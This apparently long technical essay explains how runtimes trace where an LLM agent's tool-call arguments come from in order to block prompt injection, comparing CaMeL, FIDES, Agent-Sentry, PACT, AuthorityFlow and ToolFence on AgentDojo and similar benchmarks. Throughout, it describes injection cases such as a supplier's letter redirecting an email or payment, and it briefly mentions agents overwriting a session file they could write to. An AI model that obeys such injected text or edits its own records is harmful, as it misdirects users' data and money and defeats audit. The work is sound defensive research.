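| A reference to the target is already in memory at the start | A handle left over from an earlier task receives the attacker's text | No guarantee | Stops it | Stops it |

Capabilities suffice only under severe conditions. Neither the deputy's code nor the initial memory may contain a reference to a protected location that the attacker wants to change but can't write to directly. An assistant that works for Ana can hardly meet these conditions, because it's useful for updating records that her suppliers can't, and it reads the suppliers' letters to do so.

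Some outside influence is also legitimate. The compiler's user affects the billing file by submitting a longer program, and Tymshare wanted that. Rajani and colleagues therefore let a programmer mark parts of a program as *endorsed*, which exempts those parts from their definition of a confused-deputy attack. For Ana, the company would have to decide which influence to endorse. A supplier's invoice should determine the amount in the draft payment, for example, but perhaps not the account that receives the money.

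Tracking every influence stops all the attacks in the paper without restrictions on the program, but it also halts two of the five harmless examples. In one, a program copies a value from a less trusted location to a more trusted one, with no attacker present. Ana's assistant does the same whenever it copies an amount from a genuine invoice into a payment record.

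## How can a runtime tell where an argument came from?

Rajani and colleagues could track influence because they modelled the deputy as a program, in which a tracker can follow the assignments and conditions behind each value. A language model has no similar steps to follow, and any part of the text it reads can affect any argument it writes. The runtime needs *argument provenance*, a record of the sources behind each value, and must get it without seeing how the model arrived at the value.

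The cautious solution is to assume the worst. The runtime attaches a *label*, such as "trusted" or "untrusted", to everything the model reads. If the model has read n texts with labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, its output gets the combined label:

ℓ(output) = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

The symbol ⊔ means join, and joining "trusted" with "untrusted" gives "untrusted". This strict rule never misses an influence. But once the assistant has opened one supplier's letter, everything it writes counts as untrusted, including the number 1041 that Ana typed herself.

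*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested the strict rule on an ordinary GPT-4o agent doing the AgentDojo tasks without any attack. Blocking consequential calls that the rule labelled untrusted reduced the share of banking tasks the agent completed from 98.8% to 37.5%, and the share of Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20.0%.

A looser rule would label a value only with the text it matches. Ana's 1041 would be trusted again, but the rule would miss other kinds of influence. Suppose a supplier's letter is in the conversation when the assistant writes an email:

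- The model may copy a value. The letter contains an address, and the same address appears as the recipient.
- The model may transform a value. The letter mentions "the third of June", and the argument is `2026-06-03`.
- The letter may steer a choice. The company directory lists two people called Maria, and a remark in the letter leads the model to pick the one in sales.

In the last case, the address came from the company's own directory, so a search for its source finds nothing suspicious.

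Costa and colleagues describe a method that searches for a smaller set of messages leading to a comparable response. The model then answers again using only those messages, and the new answer gets only their labels.

### Writing the plan before reading the letter

A system can avoid the mixing by never letting one model read everything. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), divides the work between two models and an interpreter, a program that runs code line by line. Suppose Ana asks: "Send invoice 1041 to the reply address in Hartley Paper's latest letter." The first model sees this request but not the letter, and writes a short program, roughly like this:

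```
letter  = latest_letter("Hartley Paper")
address = second_model(letter, "Find the reply address")
invoice = get_invoice(1041)
send_email(address, invoice)
```

The interpreter then runs the program:

1. It fetches the letter and labels it as coming from Hartley Paper.
2. It passes the letter to the second model, which has no tools. That model returns an address, and the interpreter gives `address` the same label as the letter.
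3. It fetches invoice 1041. The number is part of the program, so it came from Ana's request.
4. Before it sends the email, it compares the labels with a policy, and either runs the call or stops.

Suppose the letter also contains an instruction to mail out the payroll file. The second model might follow it, but that model can only return text, which ends up in `address`. The instruction can't add a line to the program, because the model that wrote the program never saw the letter. The letter can still supply a bad address, but the label shows where the address came from, and the policy determines whether a letter may supply a recipient.

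This works well for copied and transformed values, because the interpreter carries out each step itself. Steered choices are harder to trace. Suppose the program sends disputed invoices to the legal department and all others to accounts. Both addresses are in the program, so both count as Ana's, although the content of the letter determines which one the program uses. The interpreter records this influence only if it also labels values according to the conditions that selected them.

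The first model also has to write the program before it knows what the data contains, so it can't do much with a request such as "do whatever is due today on my to-do list". Later tests found that CaMeL gives strong protection but prevents a lot of ordinary work. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but had a utility of only 31.0% on ordinary runs. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a completion rate below 45% on different tasks.

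### Hiding untrusted text in variables

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, lets the agent plan as it goes. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classifies both CaMeL and FIDES as versions of the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. The pattern keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's context.

When a tool returns a field that is less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can put that name into a later call, and the runtime fills in the contents along with their label. One call can therefore have a trusted recipient and an untrusted body.

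Suppose Ana asks the assistant to check her three latest emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to add the meeting to her calendar. FIDES could handle the task like this:

1. The planning model calls `read_emails`. The runtime stores the emails and shows the model the name `#read_emails_0`.
2. The planning model has a second model, which has no tools, read that variable and report whether it contains a meeting request. The runtime allows only "yes" or "no" as the answer.
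3. The planning model opens the answer.
4. If the answer is "yes", the second model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planning model calls `set_event` with that variable.

The planning model has now read one untrusted word. Costa and colleagues argue that a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer because it is unlikely to carry an injection. FIDES therefore adds an answer's type to its label and ranks the types from lowest to highest as yes-or-no, a choice from a list, and free text.

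A short answer can't contain an instruction, but it can still influence a choice. One yes-or-no answer can determine whether an invoice goes to the legal department or to accounts. Seven can identify any one of Ana's 120 invoices, since 2⁷ is 128.

FIDES also labels data with the people who may read it. If Ana and Ben may read an invoice, and Ben and Carla may read a letter, only Ben may read a text that combines them. Costa and colleagues prove that their labels prevent direct flows of secret data to places an outsider can see. The proof doesn't cover what the outsider can infer from the order of the agent's calls. To prevent such inferences, the system would have to forbid almost every publicly visible call after the agent has read a secret.

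In the 2025 tests on AgentDojo, the researchers counted 152 successful injections against the ordinary GPT-4o agent without checks. With the checks on, none succeeded against either FIDES or the ordinary agent under the strict rule. The benefit of FIDES was therefore that it completed more ordinary tasks than the agent under the strict rule, about 50% compared with 42%, averaged over the four domains. The agent without checks completed 84%.

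Much of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. Even with the policy checks off, the FIDES agent's task completion rate was 23.7 percentage points lower than the ordinary agent's. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the gap was only 6.3 points. Both models are old, so the 50% figure is weak evidence of how a current model would do.

The result of zero successful attacks calls for more caution because Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack in the test could arrive through a mislabelled field. A company has to label its fields without knowing which ones future attacks will use. The tests also left out the restricted answers, which the researchers considered unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks.

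A label can mark data as trusted even when an outsider chose it. In one banking task, the user asked the model to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the untrusted transaction description but treated amounts and dates as trusted, although anyone who pays money into an account chooses the amount. The model classified a large payment as suspicious based on its amount alone and changed the password, which the policy allowed.

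### Having the agent declare its sources

Agent-Sentry leaves the agent's design alone and has the model report where it got each argument. The runtime adds two fields per argument to every tool's schema, one for the source and one for how the model derived the value: "verbatim", "derived" or "generated". A call might then contain:

```
"recipient": "orders@hartley.example",
"recipient_source": "call_2",
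"recipient_derivation": "verbatim"
```

The runtime removes the extra fields before the tool runs and uses them to build a *provenance graph*, with a node for Ana's request and one for each tool call. Here an arrow leads from call 2 to the email. If call 2 took an argument from call 1, another arrow connects those two, so the runtime can follow a value back through several steps. A chain of two or more untrusted sources is a warning sign, because an injection may have passed through them on its way to the call.

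The model may name the wrong source for an argument, so Agent-Sentry compares the named source with the text. If the model lists Ana's request as the source of an address that appears only in a supplier's letter, Agent-Sentry finds a mismatch. If the named source doesn't exist, Agent-Sentry treats the source as unknown.

Up to three layers then decide whether to allow the call:

1. A classifier looks at the graph and returns "allow", "block" or "ambiguous". Sequeira and colleagues built two versions, one that learns from earlier runs and one that combines eleven hand-written tests.
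2. Ambiguous calls go to a list of argument values from earlier legitimate runs. According to the description, a value passes if it is on the list and has a trusted source, although the printed formula seems to let a listed value pass whatever its source.
3. A language model judges the remaining calls, using the user's request and short excerpts from the sources.

One email address in AgentDojo shows why an argument's source matters. In some tasks, the user wants to send mail to this address. In another, the user asks only to delete a calendar event, and an injection tries to send mail there. An allowlist must get one of these cases wrong. In the injection case, Agent-Sentry detects that the address came from a tool result and passes the call to the judge, which blocks it because the user never asked for an email.

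The results depend heavily on which runs the researchers used to set up the system:

| Version | Set up on | Tested on | Attacks blocked | Ordinary runs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written tests | All AgentDojo and AgentDyn runs | The same runs | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| Hand-written tests | Four fifths of those runs | The remaining fifth, in rotation | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Hand-written tests | The researchers' own, larger benchmark | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 95.0% | 79.1% |
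| Learned classifier | The researchers' own, larger benchmark | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 90.9% | 64.4% |

AgentDyn is a similar benchmark with more open-ended tasks. The first row has the figures from the abstract, but the other rows are more informative because a company would get new requests. In the last row, the system stopped more than a third of the ordinary runs. All the figures come from replaying recorded runs, so they show which calls the system would allow, but not whether an agent would recover after a refusal.

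On the researchers' own benchmark, the full system with the learned classifier blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of ordinary runs. The judge alone blocked 95.4% and allowed 98.0%, but only with a carefully tuned prompt. With an untuned prompt, the same model blocked 75.5% and allowed 82.0%. The graph therefore mainly made the system faster and less dependent on the judge, which was needed for only 3.1% of calls.

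Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that the reports are unreliable, because the model that writes them has also read the injection. Comparing a report with the text can expose a false claim of copying, but it reveals little about a "derived" value. If a letter steers the model towards the wrong Maria, a report that her address came from the directory would still be true. The judge can also miss a fake invoice that looks genuine apart from the account number, because it looks for passages that read like commands.

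### Searching the earlier text

The runtime can also ignore the model's account and search for the value itself. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) gives a procedure that tries the most certain explanation first:

1. If the value exactly matches something the user typed or a trusted constant, it gets that source.
2. If it exactly matches a field in an earlier tool result, it gets the source of that field.
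3. If it is very likely a transformation of known values, it gets all their sources.
4. If the source is still unclear and the argument is authority-bearing, it counts as untrusted.
5. For any other argument, a language model guesses the source, and the runtime assumes the worst if the guess is uncertain.

The third step requires *normalisation*, which means converting values to a common form before comparing them, so that "3 June 2026" matches "2026-06-03" and "€1,200.00" matches "1200". This kind of search is fast and gives the same result every time. Persuasive text can't make it ignore a match, but the search can still find the wrong match.

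Suppose Ana writes, "Summarise this letter for Ben. Carla is handling the complaint, so leave her out of it." If a line in the letter causes the assistant to write to Carla instead, the first step treats her name as trusted because it appears in Ana's message. The search correctly finds where the name occurs, but it can't determine why the model used it.

Short values match by accident. A quantity of 12 may occur in dozens of places, such as dates, prices and street numbers. Agent-Sentry therefore skips values of fewer than three characters when it compares arguments with untrusted text.

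Calculated values often match nothing in the conversation. If Ana asks for the total of three invoices, for example, the sum may not appear anywhere in it. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorted the arguments in three tool-calling benchmarks by rules of this kind. In FinTrace, a set of financial queries, 45% of the values without a match were correct, compared with 97.5% of the values visible in the dialogue. A missing match is a good reason to suspect a value, but a runtime that refused every such value would also block many correct calls.

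An argument can come from a default value in the tool's schema. If the schema sets the default currency to euros, the model can fill in "EUR" although Ana said nothing about currency. In another of the benchmarks, 77% of such defaults were correct. A runtime searching for an argument's source therefore has to include the schema, and somebody has to decide whether a default counts as trusted.

### Reconstructing the derivation

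A second language model can look for origins that a text search misses. Wang and colleagues' system, AuthorityFlow, does this before each call runs. It first divides everything the agent has read into pieces that each come from a single source, so a bank's record of a payment is separate from the note somebody typed into it. For each argument, a model then lists the facts the value depends on and finds the evidence for each one.

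Suppose Ana asks the assistant to forward the latest invoice from Hartley Paper, and the model chooses 1041. That choice depends on two facts: that invoice 1041 is from Hartley Paper, and that Hartley has no later invoice. The invoice database supports the first. If the only evidence for the second is a sentence in Hartley's letter, the chain shows that the letter influenced the choice, even though the number itself is in the database. AuthorityFlow then tests whether the evidence supports each fact and whether the source of that evidence is allowed to determine the fact.

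Wang and colleagues tested AuthorityFlow on 144 pairs of tasks, one with an attack and one without. The attacks changed only a value, such as the recipient of a payment, and not the action itself. An attack succeeded if the attacker's value appeared in a call that ran. With the open model Qwen3.6-27B, AuthorityFlow reduced the success rate from 93.06% to 9.03%, or 13 of the 144 attacks. The agent completed 82.64% of ordinary tasks, down from 90.28%.

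Without the tracing of intermediate facts, attacks succeeded only slightly more often, at 11.81%, but the agent completed just 56.94% of ordinary tasks. Tracing therefore helped mostly by finding legitimate explanations for values that would otherwise look suspicious. The choice of checking model also mattered, as attacks succeeded 24.31% of the time when Llama-3.3-70B did the checking.

A reconstruction is a plausible account of where the value came from, but the agent may have reached it in a different way. The second model also reads the untrusted text, so an attacker can try to mislead it too.

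Ma and colleagues found a more basic weakness in models that judge whether an argument's value is correct. They tested seven of these judges. In one case, an agent had taken a vehicle ID from a search result of 8,560 characters, but the judges saw only the first 1,000, which didn't include the ID. All four judges whose results are reported for this case rejected the ID, although it was correct.

In a controlled test, the researchers hid the source of the correct value in the same way but left a wrong value in view. They scored judges on a scale where 100 means always rating correct values above wrong ones and 50 is no better than chance. Four judges scored between 91.89 and 99.88 with the source visible, but only between 39.80 and 49.03 with it hidden, when they tended to favour the wrong value they could see. Three of them also ran with the full history, and their scores recovered to at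 least 98.39.

Combining a judge with a text search can make this worse. In another test, Ma and colleagues showed the judges the text around each occurrence of a proposed value. These snippets always contain the value, even when it is wrong. Three of the judges each accepted between 28 and 49 of the 59 wrong values, while the largest model accepted two.

As a remedy, the researchers had another model read the full history without seeing the proposed value. This model writes a reference containing the value it expects and its source, and the judge compares that reference with the proposed value. In the test with the hidden source, this raised all four scores to at least 98.40. But when the researchers changed the expected value to a wrong one, the judges' acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points on two of the benchmarks. An attacker who can mislead the model that writes the reference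 can therefore also mislead the judge. The tests covered open models of up to 27 billion parameters and two specialised scoring models, so the largest commercial models might do better.

### Keeping a record for later

Provenance can help a runtime decide whether a call may run, and it can also help someone find out three weeks later why invoice 1041 went to a stranger. A check has to allow or refuse the call immediately with the evidence available, even if the runtime can't determine where the recipient's address came from. An audit record can leave that question open and list both places where the address appeared.

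A record also has to preserve more than a check needs. The supplier may have since changed the web page that the assistant read, so the investigator needs the text the assistant saw. The record should also include refused calls and the policy in force at the time. Even a complete record can't undo a call that has already run, such as one that sent an email.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 71 works, separates what influenced a decision from what supports it. A false note in the assistant's memory can cause a payment without being evidence for it. An investigator needs the influences to find out how an attacker got in, and the evidence to judge whether the payment was justified. AuthorityFlow's chains record evidence, so if a letter steers the assistant to an invoice that happens to fit Ana's request, the chain can justify the call without mentioning the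 letter.

The survey also distinguishes how a system produced a record from how well the record is protected against changes. An interpreter such as CaMeL's can record each step as it happens, whereas Agent-Sentry's graph is built partly from the model's own reports. Neither record is reliable if the agent can edit it. In the hotel experiment, agents with a shell overwrote the file that held their session's hotel, and they could do the same to any log file they could write to. The log should therefore be kept on a system that accepts new entries from the runtime but doesn't let the agent change old ones. A log can also be *tamper-evident*, for example if each entry contains a checksum of the one before, so that a later change to an entry no longer matches the stored checksum. The survey found few works that report such protection.

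A complete record copies much of what the assistant has read. After Ana's question about prices, the log contains text from all 120 of her invoices, and after a week it may contain invoices from every department. Anyone who can read the log can read those invoices, so the company has to check access to log entries as carefully as access to the invoice database.

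## Which sources may fill which arguments?

Once the runtime has traced a value to its source, it needs a rule for which arguments that value may fill. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to summarise the price page on Hartley Paper's website and email the summary to `ben@company.example`. The page has to supply the body of the email but shouldn't supply the recipient, so the rule has to treat each argument separately. Refusing every `send_email` call that contains text from the web would block Ana's request, and allowing them all would let a line on the page redirect the summary to a stranger.

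*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* proves that any monitor that gives one answer per call must make one of these two mistakes. It proposes PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts), a runtime monitor that applies a separate rule to each argument.

### Six roles and four trust levels

In PACT, every tool has a *contract* that assigns each argument one of six roles. The role determines how trusted a source must be to fill the argument.

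| Role | What the argument decides | Examples | Default minimum trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Where the call has its effect | Recipient, URL, file path, bank account | USER |
| Command | What the tool executes | Shell command, query that changes data | TRUSTED or USER, depending on the tool |
| Credential | Which secret the call uses | Password, API key | TRUSTED |
| Content | What the call carries | Email body, summary | EXTERNAL |
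| Selector | Which object the call picks out | Record ID, filter | Depends on the tool |
| Control | How the tool behaves | `overwrite`, `dry_run` | A conservative default |

The trust levels have a fixed order:

TRUSTED > USER > TOOL_OUTPUT > EXTERNAL

TRUSTED covers constants the runtime supplies, and USER covers what the requester typed. TOOL_OUTPUT covers structured results from internal systems, such as the company's invoice database. EXTERNAL covers web pages, emails, retrieved files and outside APIs. Since TRUSTED ranks above USER, a tool can refuse a shell command even if Ana typed it.

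*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) uses only two kinds of argument. A "derivable" argument, such as a recipient, should have a traceable source, while the agent may compose a "generative" one, such as a message body. PACT needs more roles because it also ranks sources, and a password requires a higher-ranked source than an email address does.

### One allowed call and one blocked call

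PACT attaches a tag to every value v, with three parts: the set of origins O(v), the trust level τ(v), and the set of open obligations B(v), which are conditions that still have to be met. When the assistant combines two values, PACT merges their tags:

merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

When two sources are combined, the result keeps all their origins and obligations and takes the lower of the two trust levels. A summary that draws on Ana's request (USER) and Hartley's page (EXTERNAL) is therefore EXTERNAL and has both as origins.

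For each argument, the contract sets a minimum trust level τ_min, a set F of forbidden origins and a set R of required obligations. Before the call runs, PACT makes three checks on each argument:

1. The value is trusted enough: τ(v) ≥ τ_min.
2. None of its origins is forbidden: O(v) ∩ F = ∅.
3. Somebody or something has met every obligation in B(v) and R.

If any argument fails, PACT blocks the call. Suppose the contract for `send_email` treats the recipient as a target with minimum trust USER and the body as content with minimum trust EXTERNAL, and sets no other conditions. The table compares Ana's email with one that an instruction on Hartley's page has redirected.

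| | Ana's email | The redirected email |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | `ben@company.example`, from Ana's request (USER) | `sales@rival.example`, from the page (EXTERNAL) |
| Check on the recipient | USER ≥ USER, passes | EXTERNAL ≥ USER, fails |
| Body | Summary of the page (EXTERNAL) | Summary of the page (EXTERNAL) |
| Check on the body | EXTERNAL ≥ EXTERNAL, passes | EXTERNAL ≥ EXTERNAL, passes |
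| Result | The email goes out | PACT blocks the call |

PACT would block any address from the page, even a harmless one, so it doesn't have to detect that the text on the page is an attack.

The check on origins matters when a value passes through several tools. Suppose an internal tool reformats text from a web page. The output may have the trust level TOOL_OUTPUT because an internal tool produced it, but the web page is still among its origins, so a contract that forbids web pages blocks it. When the researchers turned off the accumulation of origins in a controlled test, the share of attacks blocked fell from 100% to 80%, and all the ordinary tasks still worked.

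PACT checks only the source of each argument. If Ana types a request for invoice 2077, the number has the trust level USER and passes, so the company still needs to check her right to the invoice.

### Certificates for exceptions

Sometimes Ana wants an outside source to choose the recipient. If she asks the assistant to reply to the address in Hartley's latest letter, the address is EXTERNAL and the first check fails. At its most precise level, PACT can let the call through with a *scoped certificate*, which has four parts:

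d = (r, s, ρ, τ_max)

Here r is the check that failed, s is the trusted procedure that certifies the value, ρ is the set of roles the certificate is valid for, and τ_max is the highest trust level it can give.

The company could use a confirmation screen as the procedure. The screen shows Ana the address. When she accepts it, the certificate covers the failed trust check, but only for targets and only up to the level USER. The address then passes as a recipient. It keeps the letter as an origin and gains the screen as a second origin, so an investigator can later see both. The assistant can't use the same certificate to put text from the letter into a shell command, because a command is a different role.

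The contract has to name the permitted procedures in advance. An attack can succeed through any of them, for instance if Ana accepts the address without reading it.

### Perfect labels

The researchers first tested PACT on 17 small scenarios with correct roles and sources supplied by hand. When the contract gave arguments separate roles, PACT allowed every ordinary call and blocked every attack. With coarser contracts, it still blocked every attack, but it allowed only 8.3% of ordinary calls when the contract treated the whole call as one unit and 58.3% when all the call's arguments shared a threshold.

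In the 17 scenarios, a simplified version of CaMeL blocked six of the nine ordinary calls, and a simplified version of FIDES blocked three of them and missed five of the eight attacks. Those results are weak evidence about the real systems, because the researchers wrote these versions to represent whole-call rules. The real FIDES can allow a call with a trusted recipient and an untrusted body, and the real CaMeL labels each variable, so its policies can also treat arguments differently. PACT's advantage is a standard set of roles, which saves developers from writing such a policy from scratch for every tool.

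### Labels that the runtime has to infer

Companies don't have perfect labels, so PACT's automatic version drafts contracts from tool schemas. For example, it makes an argument called `recipient` a target. It finds sources mostly by searching the earlier text. On 20 real MCP tools, it chose the right role 87.1% of the time and the right source 77.4%.

A wrong label doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. If the runtime mislabels the source of an email's body, the body would usually be allowed anyway. When the runtime can't determine the source of a recipient, it treats the recipient as untrusted, which blocks some legitimate work but lets no attack through. The most dangerous mistake is trusting a tool's output too much, because then every value from that tool can fill arguments it shouldn't.

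The kind of error matters more than the number of errors. With half of all roles wrong at random, PACT blocked 88% of attacks in a simulation and completed 72% of ordinary tasks. When the researchers relabelled every target as content, it blocked only 40% of attacks. A company should therefore have someone review the contracts for tools that send, pay or delete. In a week-long trial with 15 tools, setting up the contracts took 75 minutes. PACT then blocked all 13 attacks and none of the other 267 calls, but the trial was too small to show how often it would err in a year.

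### AgentDojo and its tasks

The larger test used *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the source of many of the results so far. This benchmark simulates four environments: an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Together they have 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing each user task with each attacker goal from the same environment gives 629 attacked cases. The attacker's text appears in data that the agent reads during the task, such as an email or a file.

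After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated inboxes and accounts to find out whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it met the attacker's goal. A language model in the role of examiner might itself fall for the injection. The benchmark reports three rates:

- *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes without an attack.
- *Utility under attack* is the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
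- The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked cases in which it meets the attacker's goal.

The benchmark has since grown to 949 cases in version 1.2.1, according to *SecOPD* (2026). All the added cases are in the workspace, which went from 240 cases to 560.

AgentDojo has known weaknesses. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows that the attacker's text can overwrite the bill, which makes the task impossible even for an agent that resists the attack. *AgentDyn* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks because their tasks are simple and don't force an agent to change its plan, and because their outside text never contains helpful instructions. A defence that ignores all outside instructions therefore loses less usefulness on AgentDojo than it would in real use.

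### PACT on AgentDojo

The researchers ran five models on all 97 tasks and all 27 attacker goals. These are the results for the three that they call the strongest:

| Agent model | No defence: tasks completed, attacks stopped | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4%, 96.3% | 29.9%, 100% | 38.1%, 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4%, 96.3% | 28.9%, 100% | 42.3%, 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8%, 88.9% | 30.9%, 100% | 46.4%, 100% |

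PACT completed 8 to 16 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks than CaMeL at the same security. For the other two models, Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus, PACT's security is 100% in the paper's table but 96.3% in its text, a difference of one attack.

The security figures are much weaker evidence than they look. They are all multiples of 1/27, so each attacker goal seems to have counted once, and most of the attacks failed without any defence. On Qwen-max, PACT stopped the only attack that had succeeded, but the agent completed 37 ordinary tasks instead of 45. On GPT-4o-mini, PACT stopped three attacks, and the agent completed 13 fewer tasks. Even if all 27 attacks fail, the true security rate could be as low as about 88% (the lower end of a 95% interval).

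PACT attributes the lost tasks to wrong roles and sources, but perfect labels wouldn't recover all of them. In another AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to invite Dora to Slack and says that her email address is on her website. Both this task and the bill task need a target from an outside source, so PACT's default contract would block them even with correct labels, unless a certificate covered the value.

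### Letting the request decide

The contract for `send_email` is the same for every request Ana makes. Wang and colleagues' system, AuthorityFlow, reconstructs the facts behind each argument and also determines, for each request, which source may settle which fact.

Suppose Ana makes one of these two requests:

- "Pay the amount in Hartley's letter to the account we have on file."
- "Replace the account we have on file for Hartley with the one in its letter."

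In the first request, the letter may supply the amount but not the account. A fixed rule that letters can't supply bank accounts protects that request, but it also blocks the second, in which the letter may supply the account.

AuthorityFlow makes these decisions before it traces any values:

1. It gives each single-source piece of text a basic trust level of high, low or unknown. If a letter claims to be official, that doesn't raise its level.
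2. A language model uses the request and the tool descriptions to decide which pieces may settle which facts. For a request T, a piece r and a fact f, A_T(r, f) = 1 if r may settle f, and 0 otherwise.
3. It freezes these decisions before it looks at the values the agent has proposed.

Only then does it check the facts behind each important argument, and it allows the call only if every fact passes.

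The freeze in the third step prevents the checking model from creating a permission to justify a value it has already seen. But an attacker could still try to influence the decisions through the pieces of text, because the second step also takes them as input.

Wang and colleagues call the attack in their 144 cases *parameter poisoning*: the agent calls the tool the user wanted, but with a value chosen by the attacker. They built the cases on top of AgentDojo and ran them against other defences too:

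| Defence | Qwen3.6-27B: ordinary tasks completed, attack success | GPT-4o: ordinary tasks completed, attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.28%, 93.06% | 81.94%, 57.64% |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text for the model | 92.36%, 69.44% | 84.72%, 59.72% |
| DRIFT, which checks calls against a planned sequence | 86.11%, 39.58% | 79.86%, 37.50% |
| CaMeL with its policies | 43.75%, 0.69% | 39.58%, 2.08% |
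| AuthorityFlow | 82.64%, 9.03% | 73.61%, 5.56% |

With Qwen3.6-27B as the agent, one attack got past CaMeL and 13 of 144 got past AuthorityFlow, but AuthorityFlow let the agent complete nearly twice as many ordinary tasks. I'd choose CaMeL for an assistant that makes payments, where 13 successful attacks are far too many, and AuthorityFlow for one that drafts calendar entries.

Blocking a poisoned call doesn't finish the user's task. Under attack, the Qwen agent with AuthorityFlow completed only 27.08% of the tasks. Adding a step that proposes a corrected value and checks it again raised completion to 58.33%, with the same attack success rate.

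Wang and colleagues also removed one part of the system at a time. When each source's level of trust was fixed regardless of the request, the agent completed only 59.72% of ordinary tasks, and attacks succeeded about as often as against the full system (7.64%). When the system stopped checking whether a source was allowed to settle a fact, attack success rose to 62.50%. Adjusting trust to the request therefore mostly helps the system avoid blocking legitimate values, while the check on sources stops most of the attacks.

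### ToolFence's three bindings

*ToolFence* also takes its rules from the request, but a model writes them before the agent reads any outside text. Each argument in a permitted call gets one of three *bindings*:

- **Attested.** The value must equal one in Ana's request or in a trusted record that the runtime fixed beforehand.
- **Derived.** The value must appear in the output of a particular tool, in a particular field if the rule names one, during the current session.
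- **Free.** The agent may choose the value, because the argument decides nothing important.

For "pay 100 euros to Hartley", the recipient and the amount are attested. For "pay the bill in this file", both are derived from the tool that reads the file, so ToolFence can allow a payment that PACT's default contract blocks. The rule also has a budget of uses, usually one for a payment, so a repeated call fails. Ordinary code checks the bindings and the budget on every call.

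If the agent needs a step that the first model didn't foresee, a separate model can approve a new rule. In one test, agents under attack completed 44.3% of tasks with this approval step and 35.8% without it.

The paper sorts AgentDojo's 629 cases by comparing the calls that the user's task requires with those that the attack requires. In 524 cases, the attack needs a tool that the user's task doesn't, so a list of permitted tools could stop it. The attack uses the same tools with different values in only 85 cases, half of them in the banking suite. The remaining 20 don't fit either group. Most of AgentDojo therefore doesn't test rules about arguments.

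With Qwen3-max as the agent, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 21.2% to zero. CaMeL also stopped every attack, but the agent completed 43.1% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 64.3% with ToolFence and 66.3% without a defence. The agent took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence as it did without a defence, and 12.95 times as long with CaMeL.

On Agent Security Bench, a harder benchmark, attacks with Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 45.4% of the time without a defence and 5.1% with ToolFence. Removing the bindings, ToolFence's checks on argument values, raised the success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%.

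ToolFence did worst on AgentLAB, whose attacks spread their text over many records so that a harmful step looks like a normal part of the job. With Qwen3-max, 29.4% of those attacks still succeeded, down from 76.3%. One cause was that the second model approved overly broad rules.

### Record IDs

A rule that accepts only values the requester typed works for the email to Ben, but it blocks a request for Hartley's latest invoice because the invoice number, 1041, comes from `list_invoices`.

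The PACT paper tested such a rule on AgentDojo, with USER as the minimum for every argument. The agent completed 14 of 97 tasks (14.4%), while PACT itself completed only 18 in the same comparison. These figures match those for Qwen-turbo, a weak model that completed 20 tasks without a defence. A stronger model, which gets further into each task, would probably lose more tasks under this rule.

The table applies the typed-only rule and the three systems to `get_invoice`. It assumes that every label is correct, that PACT's contract requires at least TOOL_OUTPUT for an invoice number, and that ToolFence's first model correctly predicted the steps.

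| Where 1041 came from | Typed values only | PACT | AuthorityFlow | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana typed it | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Ana asked for the latest invoice, and `list_invoices` returned it | Blocks | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Ana asked for the invoice mentioned in a letter | Blocks | Blocks without a certificate | Allows | Allows |
| An instruction in a letter named it, and Ana didn't ask for it | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |

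In the third row, Ana's request makes the letter a legitimate source, but PACT's contract is fixed, so it can't adjust to her request. If the company lowered the minimum to EXTERNAL, the call in the fourth row would also pass.

A lookup can make a value from a letter seem more trustworthy than it is. Suppose the letter names invoice 1042 and the assistant first calls `find_invoice` with that number. The invoice database returns a record containing 1042, now labeled TOOL_OUTPUT. PACT still blocks a later call that uses the number if its recorded origins still include the letter and the contract forbids letters as a source. The call goes through if the runtime keeps only the latest source.

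Even a correct source can leave the model too much choice. `list_invoices` returns all 120 of Ana's invoices, and each invoice number satisfies both PACT's minimum and ToolFence's derived binding. If a remark in a letter leads the model to pick the wrong one, neither check detects it. ToolFence's budget doesn't help either, because it exempts calls that only read. AuthorityFlow is more likely to catch the mistake, since it requires evidence that the chosen invoice is the latest.

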